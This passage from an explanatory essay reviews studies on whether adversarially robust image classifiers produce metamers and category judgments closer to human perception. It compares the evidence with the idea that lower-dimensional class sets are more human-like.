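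More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people found easier to recognise. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks, each modified differently, were about equally robust, but people found one network's metamers much easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself does not seem to be the cause.

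They also found that people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that matter to both people and other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this idea. It found that late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but metamers made for several networks together could look natural and recognisable.

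An image that meets the criteria of several networks lies where their sets overlap, and by the counting rule for flats, this overlap has a lower dimension than the separate sets. The result fits the view that lower-dimensional sets are more human-like. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that networks share the features the task requires but differ in accidental ones, which cancel out when an image must meet the criteria of several networks.

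### Robust networks and human categories

Unrecognisable images are not an entirely fair test of a classifier's boundary between two classes, because the classifier cannot answer "none of these". *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) instead used images that contain object-like forms.

They made the images with BigGAN and an evolutionary search, which adjusted the generator's inputs until two robust ImageNet networks disagreed about the image. For example, one network might be confident that the image shows a lion, while the other is confident that it shows a golden retriever. The team made 1,008 such images using four networks and eight classes. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, and ten people judged each image.

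Each network matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer with 85.0 to 86.8% accuracy. Participants' uncertainty does not explain the gap, because the networks agreed with them only 48.0 to 52.6% of the time even when participants said they were certain.

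The average of about 50% is inevitable because the two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so exactly one matches each person's choice. It is more informative that none of the four networks stood out, since one could have done much better than its rivals. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, with realistic disagreement between people, that network reached 85.5 to 87.9%.

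Seventeen other robust networks, which the team did not use to make the images, give a fairer measure of the overall gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This comparison is still deliberately difficult because it uses images on which robust networks disagree, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

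Among these 17 networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement with people. With so few networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach statistical significance even without correcting for multiple tests, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Reznik and colleagues suggest there was no association because adversarial training only controls a network's answers in small neighbourhoods around photographs, and the images in their study lay outside those neighbourhoods.

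This experiment did not include ordinary networks, but an earlier one by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared them with robust networks on small images. When the two types disagreed, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's. Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable. Together with the metamer results, this suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception, but that further gains in robustness may not.

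That pattern fits poorly with the idea that dimension tracks human likeness. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 study, PR keeps falling as robust accuracy rises from 43% to over 70%. If lower dimension made networks more human-like, we would expect more robust networks to do better in the tests on people, but neither Feather's nor Reznik's team found a clear trend like this. The evidence is indirect because neither team estimated dimension, and a network can be robust while some of its classes still have a high PR.
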